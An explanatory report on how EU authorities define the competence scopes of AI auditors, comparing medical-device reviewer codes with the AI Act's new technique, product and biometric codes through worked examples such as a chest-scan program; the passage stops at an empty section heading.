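# Scoping AI Auditors' Competence by Technique, Application Domain or Risk

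## What an auditor's scope is and who sets it

An AI auditor is an outside organisation that assesses an AI system, the processes of the company that built it, or both. No auditor is competent to assess everything, so someone has to decide which systems and activities each auditor has authority to assess. These make up the auditor's scope. The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, gives some scopes legal force. If an auditor's scope leaves out a type of system, the auditor may not carry out the assessment that the Act requires for it.

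Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to check. An expert in image models would know how to test whether the program has learned to recognise disease or only the look of one hospital's scanner, but may not know which missed findings are dangerous and which a later scan would catch. A radiologist knows that, but may not know what to ask about training data. The company might instead hire an auditor cleared for high-stakes systems of any sort, who has long experience examining how companies manage risk and respond to incidents, but perhaps no particular knowledge of image models or lung disease.

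### Three bases for a scope

Each of these candidates represents a different way to define an auditor's scope. The scope can be based on technique, meaning the kind of AI in the system and the data it processes (for the chest-scan program, machine learning on images). It can be based on application domain, meaning the product or use (here, a medical device). Or it can be based on risk level, meaning how severe and how likely the harm is, usually expressed as a class or tier.

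Auditors of ordinary products already work under scopes that resemble all of these. *Examples of scoping* (2026), issued in June by the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, gives a set of model entries. One entry is for pressure cookers, which is a scope by product. Another covers the measurement of noise absorption by a standard method, whatever the construction product. This is the closest entry to a scope by technique, but the parallel is loose because the technique is the tester's, not the product's. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, the model scope is "Class I", and for products that touch drinking water it is risk group 1 or 2. EA offers the entries as illustrations, and none of them concerns the AI Act.

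Risk level is easy to confuse with hazard type, the kind of harm in question. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity (reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition does not include the kind of harm, so a program that misses tumours and a camera system that sorts people by ethnicity could be in the same tier. Yet the evidence that would expose a fault in one is of little use for finding a fault in the other.

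Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that using AI in a product changes the type of risk the product poses as well as the level. A procedure designed to catch flaws in physical production may not catch a system that grows more biased over time because its own outputs skew the data it learns from. An authority can therefore use a risk tier to decide how much care an assessment deserves, but not to determine what the assessor needs to know.

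### From the law to the reviewer

Under the AI Act, each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors auditors. The state may hand the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. An auditor that wants to assess AI systems under the Act applies to the authority in its own country and describes the activities, procedures and types of AI system for which it claims competence. The applicant therefore proposes its own scope, which the authority must then test. The officials who make the final decision must not be those who carried out the assessment.

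If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, describing the auditor's scope with codes from a fixed list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added this list to the Act in July 2026, and the Commission may amend it. National authorities therefore decide which codes each auditor receives, but they cannot create new ones. The Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object if an accreditation certificate supports the application, or two months if other evidence does. If nobody objects, the auditor may begin work as a notified body, the EU's term for an organisation that a member state has approved to carry out conformity assessments (checks that a product or system meets the legal requirements). The Commission publishes a list of notified bodies and the activities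 each may carry out.

A notified body that wants a wider scope must apply and be notified again. If an authority finds that a body no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can do so if the member state fails to act.

The Act is much less specific about the last link in the chain, the reviewer who examines the file on the chest-scan program. Article 31, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires a notified body to have staff permanently available who know the relevant types of AI system, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements. It does not require anyone outside the body to approve the reviewer for a particular file, so two bodies with identical scopes could assign reviewers of quite different ability.

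Other laws set competence requirements for individuals. Under the EU's pressure equipment rules, outside organisations approve the people who make permanent joints, such as welds, and the people who test equipment without damaging it. In its report on which standard suits which law, EA (2026) assigns these approvals to ISO/IEC 17024, a standard for certifying people.

Neither arrangement quite suits the chest-scan program, since few individuals know both image models and radiology, and designating a whole organisation gives little indication of who will do the audit. A scope could also attach to the team, if someone checks that its members together have the needed knowledge. The AI Act allows for this, since its staffing rule calls for administrative, technical, legal and scientific personnel without requiring any one person to be all of these. A notified body may also subcontract tasks if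 the company under assessment agrees. The body remains fully responsible for the subcontractor's work and must have enough in-house competence to evaluate it, so a body with no medical knowledge could hardly meet this requirement by briefly hiring a radiologist. In medical device regulation, codes already help match reviewers to devices.

### What accreditation tests

Accreditation is a national accreditation body's attestation that an auditor meets a competence standard for stated activities. It tests the auditor and involves no verdict on any AI system. Four standards matter most for AI:

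- ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories. A laboratory with this accreditation might run the chest-scan program on scans with known diagnoses and report the error rate.
- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, which examine an item and judge whether it meets given requirements.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that audit management systems, for instance a company's procedures for approving design changes and handling complaints.
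- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services.

Under the AI Act's procedure for outside assessment, in Annex VII, the notified body assesses both the quality management system of the provider (the company that puts the AI system on the market under its own name) and the technical documentation of the AI system. Afterwards it keeps the quality management system under surveillance. Jacobs and colleagues point out that an auditor with only a management-system accreditation lacks the competence to assess a technical system, and an inspection body lacks the competence to assess a quality management system, so each could do only about half of the assessment.

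That is why EA prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII. EA calls the procedure "more than just a QMS audit" because examining technical documentation counts as product certification. Under that standard, a certifier that relies on testing must also meet the relevant parts of the laboratory standard, and one that relies on inspection must meet the relevant parts of the inspection standard. Jacobs and colleagues accept EA's reasoning and explain why AI needs both a QMS audit and an examination of the product. Some systems go on learning after release, and others are too opaque to predict from a single examination, so an assessor has to know how the company would detect and respond to changes.

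Some commenters on EA's choices worried that ISO/IEC 17065 does not mention professional judgement, which certain procedures clearly require. EA replied that the standard's general competence clause covers it. That answer is probably good enough for boilers and lifts, where engineers broadly agree on what makes a colleague competent. Practice is less settled for image models, so a general clause leaves each accreditation body to decide for itself what good judgement is.

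EA's preferences have been mandatory for accreditation bodies since April 2023, unless a notifying authority publishes a different choice. Jacobs and colleagues describe them as expert opinion without legal force, which is compatible with this because states remain free to pick another standard. EA has since revised the rulebook containing the preferences, and national accreditation bodies have until 25 June 2027 to apply the changes, according to *Notified bodies*, a notice from Italy's accreditation body, Accredia.

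An applicant without accreditation under the AI Act may submit other documentary evidence of its competence, including papers from a designation under another EU law. This matters for the chest-scan program because, as EA notes, medical device regulation does not use accreditation to show that notified bodies are competent.

A standard alone does not set the scope either. ISO/IEC 17065 describes how a competent certifier works, and a certifier of pressure cookers can meet it in full. The authority decides, when it writes the scope, whether that certifier may also assess software that looks for tumours.

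### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk, and the providers of many such systems do the assessment themselves. The Act identifies high-risk systems through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III and a set of product laws in Annex I.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
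| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant standards or the EU's common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring, credit, education, critical infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product whose own law requires outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the product law's procedure | 2 August 2028 |

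By default, an outside assessor evaluates biometric systems. A provider can assess its own system only if official standards or common specifications exist and it has applied them in full. These rules do not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system and the procedure calls for a notified body, the public authority that supervises such systems on the market acts as the notified body.

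A company that sells hiring software faces no such check. It assesses its own product against the Act's requirements, so no one has to decide under the law which outsiders are competent to do so. The company may still pay an auditor to examine the software, but no public authority sets that auditor's scope.

An AI system in a product such as a lift or a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act only if the law on that product already requires a third-party assessment of it. Jacobs and colleagues found that this leaves a gap for custom-made medical devices. Apart from implantable devices in the highest risk class, these need no outside assessment, even when they belong to a class that would otherwise require it. AI that serves as a safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk, so it needs neither a third-party assessment nor compliance with the Act's technical requirements.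 Product laws can also let a manufacturer skip the notified body by applying official standards. The manufacturer keeps that option for a product with high-risk AI if the standards it applies, or common specifications, also cover the AI Act's requirements.

The July 2026 amendments widened what a notified body must examine when it assesses a product. Writing before the final text, Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's draft would in some cases let an auditor examine the company's organisation but not the AI system. The European Union kept the checks on technical documentation and added an assessment of the quality management system, followed by surveillance. The notified body for the chest-scan program will need competence in both, and a scope that covers medical devices and AI that processes images. Machinery is no longer covered by this arrangement, and the Commission must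 write matching AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Union postponed both dates in the table, which were originally 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. It said it did so because standards were late and national authorities were established late. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

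The rules on designation have applied since 2 August 2025, so auditors can seek a scope well before anyone is obliged to use them. This is prudent because designation can be slow. Bodies already designated under one of the product laws may temporarily assess high-risk AI in those products without a separate AI Act designation, provided an authority has already checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must apply for the AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for products take effect.

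## How medical device codes match reviewers to devices

When an EU member state designates an auditor of medical devices, called a notified body, it uses codes to specify the scope of the designation. The notified body uses the same codes to decide which of its reviewers may examine which device. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2185* (2017) lists 71 codes for medical devices and a separate set for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood.

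The regulation contains little beyond the list itself. The rules for using the list are in the *Explanatory note on MDR codes* (2019) by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of representatives of all the member states and chaired by the Commission. MDR is the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The note is not legally binding, but MDCG's *Questions and answers* (2025) encourages notified bodies to follow such guidance, partly because the EU's Court of Justice often refers to it.

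Both documents are still in use. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG guidance, in plain English*, a list that runs to November 2026, marks the note on codes as current and shows no revision since December 2019. MDCG left the note unchanged in 2025, when it revised its guidance on medical software and, in June, issued answers on how the AI Act applies to devices. The European Commission (2026) still cites the 2017 list in its new rules on notified bodies' procedures.

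### Four families of codes

MDA and MDN codes describe a device's design and intended purpose. MDA codes cover active devices, roughly those that need a power source, and the Commission counts software among them. MDN codes cover all other devices, such as hip implants and bandages. Both are vertical codes, which identify a kind of product or use. MDS and MDT codes are horizontal codes, which identify something that many kinds of product share. An MDS code marks a special characteristic, such as sterility, and an MDT code marks a production technology, such as plastic processing.

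A notified body needs people for two main jobs. Product reviewers examine a device's technical documentation, and site auditors visit the manufacturer to audit its quality management system. MDCG links the codes to these jobs as follows.

| Family | Codes in the list | How many a device receives | Whom the notified body chooses with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA (active devices) and MDN (non-active devices) | 26 and 18 | Exactly one from the two families together | Product reviewers |
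| MDS (special characteristics) | 14 | None to several: every code that applies | Mainly product reviewers |
| MDT (production technologies) | 13 | One to several: the main technologies only | Site auditors |

The roles of site auditors and product reviewers can overlap. A site auditor who checks sterilisation with ethylene oxide gas may need the MDS code for sterile devices. If product questions come up that the site auditors cannot handle, a qualified product reviewer should join the visit.

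One of MDCG's examples is a sterile surgical implant that the body partly absorbs and that releases an antibiotic. Besides its vertical code, it receives an MDS code for being sterile, another for being absorbed and a third for containing a medicine. The review team needs someone qualified for each code, but no single reviewer has to be qualified for all of them.

For MDT codes, the notified body has to decide how far back in the supply chain to look. An electronic thermometer contains processed metal and plastic, but MDCG gives it only the codes for electronic components and packaging because the manufacturer assembles it from finished components. But outsourcing does not remove a code. In another example, a company sells hyaluronic acid implants that a supplier makes from start to finish, and the device still receives the codes for biotechnology and clean rooms because the site auditors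 will need that knowledge when they audit the supplier.

### When two vertical codes fit

The rule of one vertical code per device is hard to follow when codes overlap, which they do because the Commission used more than one criterion to divide devices. Some vertical codes are defined by a field of medicine, such as MDA 0309 for eye devices or MDA 0311 for dental devices. Others are defined by a physical principle, such as MDA 0302 for treatment devices that use non-ionising radiation (light or microwaves, for instance) and MDA 0303 for devices that heat or cool the body. The vertical list therefore sorts devices partly by application domain and partly by technique.

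When a device fits more than one code, MDCG tells the notified body to use the code highest in the list. According to MDCG, the drafters placed the codes that demand very specific technological knowledge at the top. A surgical laser that corrects eyesight fits both MDA 0302, which covers radiation devices, and MDA 0309, which covers eye devices. Since MDA 0302 comes first, the notified body assigns the laser to it and looks for a product reviewer who knows radiation devices.

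The tie-break can favour physics, even for a machine that operates on eyes, because the notified body finds its medical expertise in another way. The EU's device regulation (EUR-Lex, 2017) requires staff who know both the technology and its clinical application. If necessary, the notified body must also bring in outside clinicians with direct and current experience of the device or the condition. NBOG, a group of authorities that supervise notified bodies, adds in *Guidance on the Information Required for Conformity assessment bodies’ Personnel* (2017) that a notified body should authorise these clinicians for specific medical areas as well as codes. NBOG expects a gynaecologist or urologist to assess the clinical data on a vaginal mesh, so presumably an eye surgeon would do the same for the laser.

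The order of the list is not always a good guide to specific knowledge, though. MDA 0204 is a leftover category, covering "other" active devices for monitoring or diagnosis, yet it is listed above every code for treatment devices and the codes for eyes and ears. MDCG therefore places retinal cameras, audiometers (which test hearing) and instruments that measure eye pressure together under MDA 0204. A reviewer with that code could have a background in any of these devices.

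MDCG allows exceptions. Its example is a heater-cooler unit, which it describes as changing the temperature of a patient's circulating blood during heart surgery. Two codes fit this device. MDA 0303, for heating and cooling, would normally apply because it is higher in the list, but the other devices MDCG lists under that code include heating blankets and paraffin baths. MDA 0306 covers devices that circulate blood outside the body, such as dialysis machines and the pumps in heart-lung machines. In the example, the notified body chooses MDA 0306 because reviewers with experience of those machines can better assess the risks of a heater-cooler unit. It must briefly record why it departed from the rule.

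The exception is sensible, since a code is meant to find the right reviewer. But it makes it less likely that different people will assign the same device to the same code, which is the main benefit MDCG claims for the tie-break. It can also affect who may do the work. RISE Medical Notified Body's *Notification* (2025) sets out the scope of a Swedish notified body that holds both codes. Under MDA 0303, its scope excludes only the highest risk class and short-wave diathermy, which heats tissue with radio waves. Under MDA 0306, it also excludes heart-lung bypass pumps and two related devices. A heater-cooler unit is not a pump, so RISE might be able to accept one under either code, but the exclusions suggest that it lacks the experience that would lead MDCG to choose MDA 0306.

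Manufacturers usually propose the codes, and the notified body makes the final assignment. A notified body that holds only one of two plausible codes therefore has a reason to prefer that one. The written justification provides some protection because the authority can check it.

### Why software has its own code

MDCG exempts stand-alone software from the tie-break. Any program that is a medical device in its own right, and not part of a physical device, should go to MDA 0315, "Software", whatever its medical use. Without this rule, few programs would get that code, because it is fifteenth of the eighteen in its group. For example, a program for diagnosing eye disease would have gone to MDA 0204 and one for treating it to MDA 0309.

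MDCG's reason is that assessing software "requires very specific knowledge". It cites the device regulation, under which notified bodies must set separate qualification criteria for people who assess software. Someone who knows how a dialysis machine moves blood may not be able to judge whether a program's developers tested it properly. That skill is useful for assessing software for both heart and skin conditions.

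The single code also makes it practical for a notified body to specialise in software. Medtech Insight's *Latest Notified Body Designated Under the EU's MDR Is A Software Specialist* reports on Scarlet NB, a Dutch notified body that concentrates on certifying medical software. The outlet calls this focus unusual, since notified bodies normally cover a wide range of devices. If the Commission had spread software across the codes for each field of medicine, such a specialist would have needed most of the codes on the list.

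The drawback is that the vertical code does not indicate the medical field. A notified body with MDA 0315 may have spent years on radiotherapy planning systems, the only example MDCG gives for the code, and its scope would not show whether it had ever seen a program that interprets heart rhythms.

In the same regulation, the Commission solved this problem differently for in vitro diagnostics. Stand-alone diagnostic software has a horizontal code, IVS 1009, which a notified body adds to a code for the device's purpose. A program that analyses blood results to detect cancer would have one code for cancer and another for being software. In its guidance on the diagnostic codes, MDCG (2021) also has notified bodies add codes for the main laboratory and clinical disciplines, and accepts that some devices need more than one purpose code. This arrangement records more of what reviewers have to know,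 but it also creates more codes that need qualified staff.

Neither list has a code for AI. MDA 0315 covers both a calculator that applies a published dosing formula and a neural network that has learned from a million scans. MDCG separated software from other devices because reviewing software takes special knowledge, and the same reasoning arguably applies to different kinds of software. A reviewer can check the calculator against its formula but has to judge the neural network largely by its training data and its results on new scans, and the code does not specify whether one person should be able to do both.

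### The chest-scan program in codes

The chest-scan program shows how the code families combine for an AI device. MDCG gives no AI example, so this report applies MDCG's rules to assign the codes below. The codes depend heavily on whether the company sells the program separately or builds it into a CT scanner.

| Family | Separate program | Built into a CT scanner |
|---|---|---|
| MDA or MDN | MDA 0315, software | MDA 0201, imaging with ionising radiation |
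| MDS | MDS 1010, measuring function, if it reports tumour size; MDS 1009 is doubtful | MDS 1009, device incorporating software; MDS 1010 if it reports tumour size; probably MDS 1004, machinery |
| MDT | At best MDT 2011, packaging and labelling, or MDT 2012, installation | MDT 2010, electronic components; MDT 2011; MDT 2012 |

MDA 0201 applies because MDCG lists CT equipment under it, so the notified body needs a product reviewer who understands X-ray imaging. The software still needs a qualified reviewer, because MDS 1009 applies to any device that contains software or runs on it, such as the infusion pump in MDCG's example. MDCG also requires staff to be competent for every component, even though only one component decides the vertical code. In its example, a kit contains a bone anchor, a drill and a tool for inserting the anchor. The notified body codes the kit as an orthopaedic implant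 because the anchor serves the medical purpose, but must still find people who can assess the drill.

If the program is sold separately, the main product reviewer is instead a software specialist, and knowledge of scanners and lungs has to come from others, chiefly the clinicians. It is unclear whether MDS 1009 applies, because its wording refers to devices that incorporate, use or are controlled by software, which fits software alone poorly. The Commission probably intended MDS 1009 for physical products, since for in vitro diagnostics it has one horizontal code for software that is itself a device and another for devices that incorporate software.

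The MDT row is the weakest. Every device must have at least one MDT code, and notified bodies use these codes to choose site auditors, but no MDT code describes software development, let alone collecting data or training a model. The closest codes for the separate program cover its labelling and its installation at the hospital. A site auditor could be fully authorised for both and still not know how to examine how the company gathered and labelled its scans, where many of the program's faults would begin. The regulation partly compensates by requiring at least one member of the audit team to have experience of assessing the technology concerned. If that experience is not obvious, the notified body must explain in writing why it chose the team.

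The same gap would appear if the company bought its model from a supplier. By the logic of the hyaluronic acid example, the notified body should assign codes for the supplier's main production steps and audit those steps where necessary, but it has no suitable code for a trained model.

### Conditions

A notified body may be competent for only part of what a code covers. MDN 1101, for example, includes artificial heart valves, stents and surgical stitches for blood vessels. The designating authority can then limit the code with a written condition. The notified body can also request a limited code from the start, and it should set its own conditions for any reviewer whose qualifications do not cover the whole code.

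MDCG says a condition must be unambiguous. "Condition: heart valves" fails because it could mean that the notified body may assess only heart valves or everything except heart valves. The authority should write "including only heart valves" or "excluding heart valves". The condition must also concern device characteristics that correspond to what staff know. MDCG therefore rejects limits by risk class, although RISE's scope has such a limit on nearly every vertical code.

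Real conditions can be very precise. RISE may assess monitors of vital signs under MDA 0203, but not those that record brain activity. Under its code for orthopaedic implants, it may assess only nails, screws, plates, stitches, anchors and staples. Horizontal codes can have conditions too. For sterile devices, RISE may assess only sterilisation by ethylene oxide gas and by radiation. The German notified body TÜV NORD CERT may assess more methods, including moist heat, hydrogen peroxide and plasma, according to the *Notification of a Body in the framework of a technical harmonization directive* (2024) from ZLG, the German authority that designated it.

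Authorities thus distinguish between techniques when they describe who can assess sterilisation, and they could do the same for software. The condition "excluding software that uses machine learning" refers to a feature of the device and corresponds to a recognisable body of knowledge, so it would satisfy both of MDCG's tests, provided that the authority defined machine learning. RISE's notification limits MDA 0315 only by risk class, and TÜV NORD CERT's places no condition on the code.

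Under MDCG's approach, a code without conditions should mean that the notified body's staff can cover the entire code. If so, ZLG has in effect declared TÜV NORD CERT competent for every kind of medical AI. That may well be correct, but the notification does not show whether ZLG examined this.

### From the notified body's scope to the reviewer

The designating authority approves the notified body, which then approves its own reviewers. Annex VII of the device regulation, *Requirements to be met by notified bodies* (2017), regulates this second approval in far more detail than the AI Act does. The notified body must write qualification criteria for each role and relate them to the codes in its scope. The people who set these criteria and authorise their colleagues must be employees, not contractors. The notified body must also keep a matrix of what each person may do and a record of the reasons.

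NBOG specifies that site auditors need authorisation for MDT codes, while product reviewers need it for vertical codes or MDS codes, depending on their task. Final reviewers check that colleagues followed the procedures and completed the file. Together, they must be authorised for every code on the project, though NBOG expects their knowledge to be broader and less specialised. Authorities can ask to see the personnel files, and assessment teams can examine them during visits. MDCG sets a minimum of one authorised person for each code and role.

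For the chest-scan program sold separately, the process would run roughly like this:

1. Before quoting a price, the notified body confirms that the program is a medical device, checks its risk class and identifies its codes.
2. When the company formally applies, the notified body checks that its own designation covers those codes and that it has suitable people free. If it refuses the application, it records the refusal in a system that other notified bodies can consult.
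3. It appoints one person to take charge of the project and assigns a product reviewer with authorisation for MDA 0315, and site auditors with authorisation for the relevant MDT codes.
4. A clinician who works within the notified body decides whether the clinical evidence needs a specialist, in this case perhaps a radiologist.
5. Final reviewers check the work, and a separate decision-maker may then issue the certificate.

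The notified body may use outside experts for parts of the assessment, but it must review the application, assign staff and make the final decision itself.

The company therefore gets a reviewer with documented competence in software, but not necessarily in machine learning. NBOG's criteria for people who assess software include a sound knowledge of programming, development processes, testing, cybersecurity and data protection, as well as practical programming experience, but do not mention machine learning or training data. An engineer who had spent a career on control software for infusion pumps could meet all these criteria and receive authorisation for MDA 0315.

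Some notified bodies go further on their own initiative. BSI (2025), a British standards and certification company, told manufacturers that it reviews a device's AI components separately, whether the model stays fixed after training or continues to learn. The review usually takes two days for an initial assessment. BSI bases it on a general requirement that manufacturers develop software according to the state of the art. That requirement applies to every notified body, but each decides how closely to examine the AI.

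MDCG's *Questions and answers* contain a rule that could make the practice more uniform. If a code covers a broad range of devices, a reviewer must have assessed different devices within it or receive only a limited authorisation. MDCG does not name the codes it means, but MDA 0315 is surely among the broadest. A notified body could reasonably decide that an engineer who has reviewed only conventional programs may not review a neural network, and record that limit in its matrix. The authority could see the entry, but a manufacturer looking for a notified body could not, because the published scope would still read "MDA 0315 Software".

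## How the AI Act's codes divide AI systems

The medical device codes do not distinguish AI from other software, but since 27 July 2026 the AI Act has had its own codes that do. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added them in Annex XIV, which contains 22 codes in three families, compared with 71 codes for medical devices. An auditor must already use the AI Act codes when applying for designation.

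### Three families of codes

The eleven AIP codes are for AI in products. Each refers by number to one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I, without naming the product. In order, the codes cover toys (AIP 0102), recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices (AIP 0111) and in vitro diagnostics (AIP 0112).

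The three AIB codes are for biometric systems. AIB 0201 covers remote identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. AIB 0202 covers systems that categorize people by their bodily features, and AIB 0203 covers emotion recognition. Hiring, credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III have no code, because the providers of those systems do the assessment themselves.

The eight AIH codes are for techniques. AIH 0301 mentions general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many different systems. AIH 0401 mentions agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings. The annex gives no examples, so those in the table are only illustrations.

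| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems, search and optimisation | A program that checks drug doses against rules written by pharmacists |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data | A program that predicts kidney failure from a table of laboratory results |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio | A detector of irregular heart rhythms |
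| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text | A program that sorts referral letters by urgency |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video | The chest-scan program |
| AIH 0205 | Machine learning systems that learn from their environment, unless AIH 0401 covers them | A ventilator control that improves by trial and feedback |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose AI models | A chatbot |
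| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies that no other code covers, including agentic AI | A program that plans a patient's follow-up care and books the tests |

The drafters divided the techniques by several criteria. Codes AIH 0201 to AIH 0204 depend on the data a system processes, AIH 0205 on how it learns, AIH 0301 mostly on what it produces and AIH 0401 on how new the technology is. Overlaps are therefore unavoidable. For example, a system that learns by trial and error from camera images fits both AIH 0204 and AIH 0205. The medical device list also had unavoidable overlaps because it mixes fields of medicine with physical principles.

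The wording of AIH 0205 is also ambiguous, because the annex does not define a system that "learns from its environment". The phrase could mean a system that developers trained by trial and feedback (reinforcement learning) and then froze before release, or any system that keeps learning in use. An auditor of the frozen system mainly has to examine how the developers set up the training. If the system keeps learning, the auditor also has to judge whether the company would notice when it changes for the worse. Two authorities could therefore grant the same code for different skills.

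### How the codes combine

Recital 43, in the regulation's preamble, calls the AIP and AIB codes vertical and the AIH codes horizontal. An auditor's scope is meant to contain both kinds. For the chest-scan program, the auditor would need AIP 0111 for medical devices and AIH 0204 for machine learning on images. An auditor with AIP 0111 and only AIH 0101 would have shown that it can assess device software that follows written rules, but not that it can assess a neural network. MDA 0315, the medical device code for software, cannot be used to distinguish between these two competences.

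Under the recital, AIH codes "can be applied in conjunction with" the vertical codes, but neither the recital nor the annex requires an auditor to hold at least one of each. The drafters also wrote, however, that the list should ensure that notified bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess. An authority could hardly claim to have ensured full competence if it designated an auditor with no technique code.

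A harder problem is that the annex lists individual codes rather than pairs of codes. Suppose an auditor holds the codes for toys and medical devices, and the technique codes for images and generative AI. Its medical staff may know image models and its toy staff may know chatbots, but nobody there has examined a medical chatbot. Its listed scope would still be the same as that of an auditor competent in all four combinations. An authority could avoid this by recording the pairs, or by adding written conditions like those on medical device codes, but the annex does not provide for either.

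The rules on applications make the problem more likely to arise. Under the amended Article 28, an auditor that already holds designations under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and the new designation is valid for all of those laws. Belgium objected in member states' comments of February 2026, published in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In its view, the authority for each product sector would have to determine the auditor's AI scope for that sector, and someone would then have to combine the results. Not every country will have an authority to do that. Ireland asked how a single application would work for an auditor approved for one assessment procedure under the radio equipment law and a different one under the machinery law.

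The European Parliament had deleted the single application from its version of the amendments, according to the legal news service Mondaq, but the final text keeps it wherever the product law also provides for it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, made one concession when its presidency replaced "single assessment" with "unified assessment". The presidency explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) that more than one authority may carry out the work. The device authority could therefore test the auditor's knowledge of medical AI and the toy authority could test its knowledge of AI in toys, but they still have no standard way to record that they reached different conclusions.

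### Why machinery has no code and medical devices have only one

The AIP list begins at 0102 because AIP 0101 was the code for machinery. The Commission's draft included it, but the Parliament and the Council then moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. They cited the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery law, and the particular nature of the sector. The other laws and their codes kept their numbers.

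The AI requirements that the Commission must write into the machinery law have to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and several of the provider's duties, but need not reflect its rules on notified bodies. An auditor that examines a robot's machine-learning safety function will therefore apply much the same requirements as one that examines a lift, but no authority will have to give the robot's auditor an AIH code. Yet technique matters in the machinery law itself, which, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, requires an outside assessor for machine-learning components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

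Medical devices have a single code for a different reason: the device regulation's own codes still apply. The recital describes AIP codes as reference codes that link a designation under the AI Act to one under a product law. The assessment follows the procedure in the device regulation, so the auditor also needs the right device codes. RISE, the Swedish notified body whose scope excludes monitors of brain activity, could not use AIP 0111 to assess an AI system in such a monitor. The drafters therefore did not have to copy the 71 device codes, which separate products such as heart valves, scanners and software, into the AI Act and keep both lists up to date.

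Finding out what an auditor may assess requires reading its two scopes together, and even that may not be enough. For example, an auditor might be designated for software and for dialysis machines, and hold AIH 0202 for signals because of its experience with programs that read heart rhythms. Neither scope would show whether it knows how to assess a dialysis machine that uses machine learning to interpret its own pressure sensors.

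France wanted to delete AIP 0111 and AIP 0112. It argued in the Council of the EU's collection of comments that notified bodies for devices and diagnostics already have codes that prove their competence, and that two more would only add paperwork. It proposed that Article 30 refer to codes in other EU laws instead. France mentioned software codes in particular, and pairing one of these with an AIH code would have described an auditor more precisely than AIP 0111 does. Its claim about competence is less convincing, since no device code mentions machine learning and an auditor can earn MDA 0315 without any experience of neural networks. The Parliament and the Council kept both AIP codes.

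### Three systems in codes

For the chest-scan program, AIP 0111 and AIH 0204 apply whether the company sells it separately or builds it into a CT scanner. That choice changed most of the codes under the medical device list, but here the codes depend on how the program works. If it also takes the patient's age and smoking history from a table, AIH 0201 seems to apply as well. If the company builds it on a general-purpose model that accepts images, AIH 0301 applies instead of AIH 0204, because the heading above the machine-learning codes excludes such systems. The auditor would still have to test whether the program finds tumours in images, but the auditor's code would no longer show competence to do so.

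An emotion-recognition system needs more codes from the start. For example, market researchers may use one to judge from viewers' faces and voices how they feel about an advertisement. Its vertical code is AIB 0203, and it also needs AIH 0204 because it processes video and AIH 0202 because it processes audio. If it also transcribes and analyses what viewers say, AIH 0203 fits too.

An auditor with only the image code could miss serious faults in this system. The auditor might check carefully that the system reads faces equally well for people of different ages and skin colours, but not think to test whether the voice model misclassifies a regional accent as anger. The faults may also lie in how the system weighs face against voice, for example when a viewer smiles but sounds bored, and no code covers the skill of testing such a combination.

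The Act may not require an outside assessment of the toy with a chatbot at all. The chatbot first has to count as a safety component. Under the July 2026 amendments, this includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a chatbot that encouraged a child to swallow a battery would surely do so. A storytelling chatbot would therefore count, even though it may look like AI that serves only user assistance or convenience, which the amendments exclude. Even then, the manufacturer can avoid a notified body if the toy law permits it and official standards cover both the toy and the AI.

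If the toy does need a notified body, AIP 0102 and AIH 0301 are the obvious codes. A toy with a microphone may also need AIH 0202 if one model turns the child's speech into text and a second model writes the answer. If a single generative model takes in and produces speech, AIH 0301 would be enough without AIH 0202. The two toys might therefore need auditors with different scopes, even though they would seem the same to a child.

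The toy's vertical code is also uncertain, because a Wi-Fi connection may bring it under the radio equipment law, which has the code AIP 0106. The amendments limit this overlap, since a product that needs outside assessment solely for reasons such as radio interference is not high-risk on that ground. A toy that also judged a child's mood from the sound of the child's voice would come under AIB 0203, the emotion-recognition code. When a system is covered by both a product law and Annex III, Article 43 requires the provider to follow the product law's procedure. It does not settle whether the auditor needs the emotion-recognition code as well as the toy code, but the auditor probably should have both, since the purpose of the list is full competence.

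### When several technique codes fit

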